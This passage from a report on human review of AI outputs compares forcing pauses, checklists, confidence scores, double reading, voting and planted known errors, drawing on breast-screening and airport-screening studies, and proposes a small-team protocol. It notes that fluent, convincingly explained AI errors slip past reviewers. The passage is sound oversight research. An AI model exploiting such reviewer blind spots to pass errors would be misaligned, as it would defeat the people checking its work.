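A checklist makes a reviewer look at things she might otherwise skip. Buçinca and colleagues list checklists among the forcing techniques used in medicine, but no experiment in this section tested one. The evidence for using checklists to review AI is therefore indirect.

That evidence suggests the content of the list matters. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* often ran generic checks, so asking "Did you test the code?" wouldn't have helped them, but a question about the particular fault might have. The guiding questions that GPT-4 wrote for Recchia and colleagues' participants were in effect a checklist from the system under review, and they didn't help. A list based on errors the system has made seems more promising, though it would need testing too. People can also tick boxes without looking, much as Bainbridge's operators could write down readings without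 noticing them.

Every procedure takes time. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters with quotations needed about four minutes per sentence. Answering first requires the reviewer to do the whole task herself, which may remove most of the reason for using AI. Schlicker and colleagues note that regular unaided practice may compensate for this by preserving skills that people would otherwise lose.

An employer can compare the costs and benefits directly. Adding a procedure is worthwhile if

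errors × fall in miss rate × cost of a miss > good outputs × rise in false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + cost of the time

Suppose a 30-second wait has the effects the meal experiment suggests, lowering the miss rate by 16 points and raising the false-alarm rate by 5. Suppose also that a miss costs $200 and a false alarm costs $4. Over 1,000 outputs, the wait takes 8.3 hours, which costs $500 at $60 an hour.

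If 50 of the outputs are wrong, reviewers catch 8 more errors, worth $1,600. They also raise about 48 more false alarms, costing $190. After also subtracting the cost of waiting, the employer gains $910. If only 10 outputs are wrong, reviewers catch 1.6 more errors, worth $320, but the false alarms and the waiting cost about $700, so the employer loses about $380. When errors are rare, a slow procedure makes sense only if a miss is very costly or if something else, such as a tested confidence score, can pick out the riskiest outputs.

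| Procedure | Effect on misses | Effect on false alarms | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, or another forced pause | Fewer in the meal experiment, no fewer in the heart-sound trial | Probably slightly more | High if the reviewer must do the whole task; 30 seconds per output for a wait | Moderate, but conflicting |
| Evidence without a verdict | No significant change from unaided review; fewer than with the full output | Fewer, until reviewers gain experience | Time to read the evidence | Moderate, from one large study |
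| The AI's confidence | Fewer if errors get low scores, more if they get high ones | Fewer if right answers get high scores, more if they get low ones | Low, after testing the score | Good that people follow scores; weaker on the benefit at work |
| Two likeliest answers | No clear change | Fewer on questions where the AI is unsure | Low | Weak, from 122 questions |
| Splitting up the task | Unclear; very poor results on deception | Unclear | Moderate | Weak |
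| AI critic | Unclear; people with a critic didn't beat the critic alone | Possibly more if the critic invents faults | Time to check each complaint | Weak |
| Debate | Unclear; accuracy sometimes better than after hearing one side | Unclear | Up to 600 words of reading per decision in Carro and colleagues' experiments | Moderate against consultancy, weak against trusting the model |
| Checklist | Unknown | Unknown | Rises with the length of the list | Indirect only |

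## How should an oversight team combine and test its reviewers?

An employer who can't make one reviewer reliable enough can add another. How much this helps depends on whether the second reviewer catches the errors that the first one misses. If each misses 40% of an AI system's errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If their misses are correlated, the share is

both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

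where m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.4, both miss 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 25.6%.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they never talk to each other. Suppose half of the AI's errors come with a convincing explanation, and each reviewer misses 70% of those and 10% of the others, or 40% overall. Both reviewers then miss 49% of the convincing errors and 1% of the rest, or 25% of all errors. Reviewers who took the same training may also share gaps in their knowledge, and a reviewer who sees her colleague's approval may look less carefully.

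### Two readers in breast screening

Many breast screening programmes have two specialists read every mammogram, so they offer unusually good evidence on what a second reviewer adds. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed up 99,013 Dutch mammograms. Two radiologists read each one without seeing the other's verdict, and the programme recalled a woman for more tests if either thought it necessary.

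The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. Six more were found because the staff who took the images had flagged them, and 162 appeared between screenings. Of the 866 cancers, the first reader missed 29%, and both readers missed 19%. If the second reader was as good as the first and their misses were independent, both would have missed only about 8%. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.54 between their misses.

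That is probably too high, because some cancers that appear between screenings couldn't have been seen earlier. If this was true of half of the 162, the correlation would be about 0.38. The second reader also recalled 530 women who didn't have cancer, or about six for every extra cancer found.

In the Dutch study *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict but was supposed to decide before looking. One radiologist missed 36% of cancers and two missed 31%. Replacing the second radiologist with two radiographers, the staff who take the images, would have cut this to 25% if the programme had recalled every woman flagged by any of the three readers. Under the same rule, two radiologists would still have missed 31%. The gain could come from the radiographers' different training or from the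 radiologists not seeing their verdicts. But the radiographers would also have raised the share of women recalled from 1.4% to 2.0%, so part of the gain may come from a greater willingness to recall.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women in England to examine how seeing the first reader's verdict affects the second reader. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that verdict and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second recalled about 2.3% of women either way. Seeing the verdict therefore seems to have made second readers more likely to agree with a recall, but not more likely to agree that nothing was wrong. There was no clear difference in how many cancers were found. In a Dutch comparison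 that the paper cites, however, 83% of cancers were detected when the second reader couldn't see the first verdict and 76% when they could. Most English centres used only one of the two procedures, so other differences between centres may have affected the English results.

A second reviewer can also lead the first to make less effort, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In some experiments on monitoring automated systems, people checked a machine less often when they believed that a crewmate was checking it too. But *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that when two people inspected simulated mammograms without seeing each other's results, neither made less effort or found fewer targets.

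None of these studies gave two readers the same AI advice. However, *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (2025) found that people corrected a mistake more easily if only one model had made it than if two models shared it. A second AI system may therefore help least with the errors that people find hardest to correct. Even so, trained face examiners were more accurate when paired with an algorithm than with another person, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers find combination of human experts and algorithms most accurate*. This could be because people and algorithms make different mistakes, or because the algorithm was very accurate.

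### Taking the more confident answer

When two reviewers disagree, a simple rule is to take the more confident one's answer. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied how pairs do this naturally. Two people watched two brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person alone chose the display they thought had the higher-contrast patch, and if they disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer.

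Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member, even when nobody told them whether they had been right. That is encouraging for supervisors, who rarely find out. The advantage disappeared when partners could share only their choices and not discuss how sure they were. The results fitted the formula

pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

where s₁ and s₂ are the members' individual sensitivities. Two equal members are together 41% more sensitive than either alone. But if their sensitivities are 1.0 and 0.3, the pair's is 0.92, so the stronger member would do better by ignoring her partner. The break-even point is a weaker member with about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity. When the researchers secretly made the task harder for one person, most pairs below this point did worse than their better member.

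Partners can benefit from combining their answers without meeting. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) gave people the same kind of task individually, paired them up afterwards and took the more confident answer each time. He first adjusted everyone's confidence ratings to the same average and spread, so that habitually confident people wouldn't always win. The better member of each pair was right 67.8% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the more confident answer. With groups of three, the most confident answer was right 71.9% of the time.

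Koriat then tried the rule on problems that most people get wrong, using lines and shapes that he had partly chosen to be misleading.

| | Better member | Weaker member | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people are right | 82.5% | 82.6% | 85.9% |
| Most people are wrong | 26.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% |

(The better member is the one with the higher score over all the problems.)

His explanation is that confidence follows what most people would answer, which is usually but not always correct. People who think Sydney is the capital of Australia tend to be surer than people who say Canberra. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* describes a similar pattern in medical experts who gave conflicting diagnoses of the same case months apart. Choosing the diagnosis they had been surer of helped on "kind" cases and hurt on "wicked" ones.

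Most reviewers would probably approve a fluent, plausible AI error. If so, a rule of siding with the more confident reviewer would let a confident approval overrule a hesitant objection when the objection matters most. Koriat didn't test AI errors, so this is an inference, but it is a good reason not to settle disagreements by confidence alone.

One overconfident member can also make this rule fail. Suppose one reviewer is right 80% of the time and her confidence varies between 60% and 90%. Her colleague is right 60% of the time but always says he is 95% confident. The rule always picks his answer, so the team is right only 60% of the time. Koriat's adjustment wouldn't fully solve this, because it gives both people the same average confidence despite their different accuracy. The team would do better to use each reviewer's past accuracy and treat the colleague's "95%" as 60%.

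Discussion may help too. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) measured how confident people habitually were, then gave 105 pairs general-knowledge questions. In pairs with one confident and one unconfident member, accuracy rose by 4.6 points when partners saw each other's answers and confidence ratings, and by 10.3 points when they talked and agreed on an answer. Pairs of unconfident people gained about the same amount from both methods. Perhaps talking makes a confident person give reasons. However, the accuracy scores were not very reliable because each person answered only ten questions under each condition.

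*The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that a fixed, non-verbal confidence scale removed the harm done by a less able partner, but equally able partners gained less from it than from free conversation. A team could get some of both benefits by having reviewers record their confidence ratings first and then discuss only the cases where they disagree.

### Votes and track records

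With three or more reviewers, a team can vote. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* found that groups of radiologists who pooled their separate readings had more hits and fewer false alarms than the best radiologist in the group. The gains levelled off at about nine people. A researcher who worked on an analysis of more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors told the Max Planck Society in *Diagnoses* that if abilities differ too much, it makes more sense to rely on the best doctor.

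Voting doesn't necessarily prevent many misses. The table shows what would happen if each reviewer independently missed 40% of errors and wrongly rejected 10% of good outputs.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, and either can reject | 16% | 19% |
| Three reviewers, and the majority decides | 35% | 3% |
| Three reviewers, and any one can reject | 6% | 27% |

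A majority vote greatly reduces false alarms but hardly reduces misses. If each reviewer missed 60% of errors, a majority vote would miss 65%. A team that is mainly worried about misses should therefore look more closely whenever any reviewer objects.

A simple vote also gives every reviewer equal weight, regardless of skill. If three reviewers are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 79% of the time, much less often than the best reviewer alone. *Making better decisions in groups* recommends giving more weight to more reliable people. The standard weight for someone who is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for the best reviewer and 0.4 for each of the others, so she outvotes them both.

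But overall accuracy can hide missed errors, so a team needs to weight each reviewer's approvals and rejections separately. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs, her rejection multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and her approval multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44.

Reviewers' confidence can add information to a vote. According to an abstract quoted by MindBlog (2017), averaging people's confidence worked better than majority voting for finding targets in large images. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, though, general practitioners' confidence tracked their accuracy on written cases but not in a second data set that used actors as patients. A team should check that its own reviewers' confidence tracks their accuracy before giving it any weight.

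### Planting known errors

To use track records, a team has to know which errors its reviewers missed, and in ordinary work it usually doesn't. Airports address this with *threat image projection*. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the security officer notices, and gives the officer feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

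An AI team could do the same by inserting known errors into the stream of outputs and withdrawing them before anyone acts on them. It would need quite a lot of them. A reviewer who misses none of 30 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%, because someone with that rate has about a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error on her miss rate is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or about 8 percentage points either way. Comparing reviewers takes more planted errors, about 290 for each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one who misses 20% of errors from one who misses 30%.

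Planting the same errors for two reviewers also shows whether their misses are correlated. Two reviewers who each miss about 40 of 100 errors should miss about 16 of the same ones if their misses are independent, and about 26 if the correlation is 0.4. The team should also mix in outputs it knows are good, to measure false alarms. In Duijm and colleagues' study, radiologists who found a larger share of cancers also tended to refer more women for tests (a correlation of 0.75).

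Planted errors may not resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 projected images, and the officers considered 34% of them unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through other objects, and others were in implausible places, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The officers considered 65% of images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of images of bags. Officers may learn to look for such oddities instead of threats, and the researchers think the catch rate is probably higher than it would be for real threats. They still consider the rate useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on projected images also do better on a certification test.

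The most realistic errors to plant in AI outputs are probably ones the system made earlier. However, a team can reuse only the errors that somebody caught, and those may be the easier ones. The team can also add errors that came to light later through complaints or accidents. If reviewers miss far fewer planted errors than real ones of the same type, they have probably learned to recognise the test.

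Planting errors also changes how reviewers behave, because it makes errors more common. The supervisor in the earlier example adjusts her criterion to the AI's error rate. Adding about 42 planted errors to every 1,000 outputs would raise the share that are wrong from 1% to 5% and her catch rate from 7% to 50%, but she would also reject many more good outputs. This change would help if misses are worse than she assumes, but her measured miss rate would no longer apply if the planting stopped.

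### Choosing reviewers by what they catch

People differ widely in how much they notice. The eight radiologists in Duijm and colleagues' study each found between 51.5% and 75% of cancers, and their detection rates had almost no correlation with their experience. This suggests that a manager can't choose between experienced reviewers by their years of service. The study doesn't show whether experience helps beginners, because all eight radiologists had read screening mammograms for more than three years.

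The same question arises in face recognition, where police often have an algorithm propose a match and a person confirm it. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (2026), Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared their judgements of how similar faces looked with those of six algorithms. People who were better at recognising faces agreed with the algorithms at least 15% more often, depending on the model, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*. In CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi said that the average person may be no better than a given model, and that reviewers' ability needs to be measured just as models' ability does.

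The study supports testing reviewers, but it measured agreement about similarity, not how many of the algorithms' mistakes people caught. If the best face recognisers see faces much as the algorithm does, they may mistake the same pairs of strangers for one person. A skilled reviewer whose errors overlap with the AI's might then be less useful than a slightly weaker one whose errors differ. To find out, an employer would have to test candidates on cases the AI got wrong and some it got right.

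### A protocol for a small team

The following procedure is for two reviewers and a lead who checks disputed cases. Nobody has tested the whole of it.

Before the work starts, the lead tests candidates on outputs already known to be good or wrong and picks two who catch many errors and miss different ones. Each reviewer judges every output without seeing the other's verdict, and records a decision, a confidence rating and the reason for any rejection. One reviewer could work from the source material without the AI's explanation, so that a persuasive explanation can't mislead both.

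Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that each reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs. If the reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.4 and their false alarms are independent, the results will be roughly as follows.

| | Wrong outputs | Good outputs | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 13 | 770 | 1.6% |
| They disagree | 14 | 171 | 7.8% |
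| Both reject | 23 | 10 | 71% |

The team rejects outputs that both reviewers reject and sends the 185 disagreements to the lead, regardless of which reviewer was more confident. Because the lead has a specific objection to investigate, we assume that she catches 80% of the disputed errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the disputed good outputs. The team then misses about 16 errors and raises 18 false alarms, compared with 20 and 95 for one reviewer alone. Most of the improvement is in false alarms, because both reviewers missed 13 errors, which therefore never reached the lead.

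Confidence ratings can help the lead find some of those 13. If one reviewer gives "70% sure" approvals to 12% of planted errors and 6% of good outputs, that rating doubles the odds that an output is wrong. If a second reviewer gives the same rating to 4% of planted errors and 8% of good outputs, the rating halves the odds when it comes from him. The lead uses any time she has left to check the jointly approved outputs with the highest odds of being wrong.

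She also plants 25 errors a week, the same ones for both reviewers, and shows each reviewer the ones they missed. After four weeks she has planted 100, enough to estimate each person's miss rate to within about 10 percentage points. If more than, say, 30 of the 100 are missed by both reviewers, she changes the procedure or stops using the AI for that task. She should also check the AI system if rejections suddenly rise, since the people in the heart-sound trial mostly failed to notice that their AI was getting worse.

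| Part of the protocol | What researchers have tested | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing reviewers by ability | Radiologists' detection rates and people's face recognition vary widely | That testing candidates on AI errors would produce a better team |
| Independent first judgements | Hidden verdicts in breast screening, with mixed results on misses | That the results carry over to AI outputs, and that giving reviewers different material makes their misses less correlated |
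| Recorded confidence | Combining answers by confidence in perception, general knowledge and diagnosis | Correcting each person's ratings with planted errors |
| Planted errors and feedback | Airports use them routinely, and scores agree with a certification test | That they reduce missed AI errors |
| Escalating disagreements | An English analysis that Cooper and colleagues cite found more cancers and fewer recalls than with one reader | The lead's assumed catch rate, and the limits for stopping |

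The procedure is also expensive. If an ordinary review costs $4 and the lead's costs $8, the second reviewer and the lead add about $5,500 per 1,000 outputs, not counting the cost of planting errors. The team prevents about four misses and 77 false alarms. At $4 per false alarm, the procedure is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about $1,200. A team whose misses cost less could use two reviewers only for its riskiest outputs and still plant errors for every reviewer.
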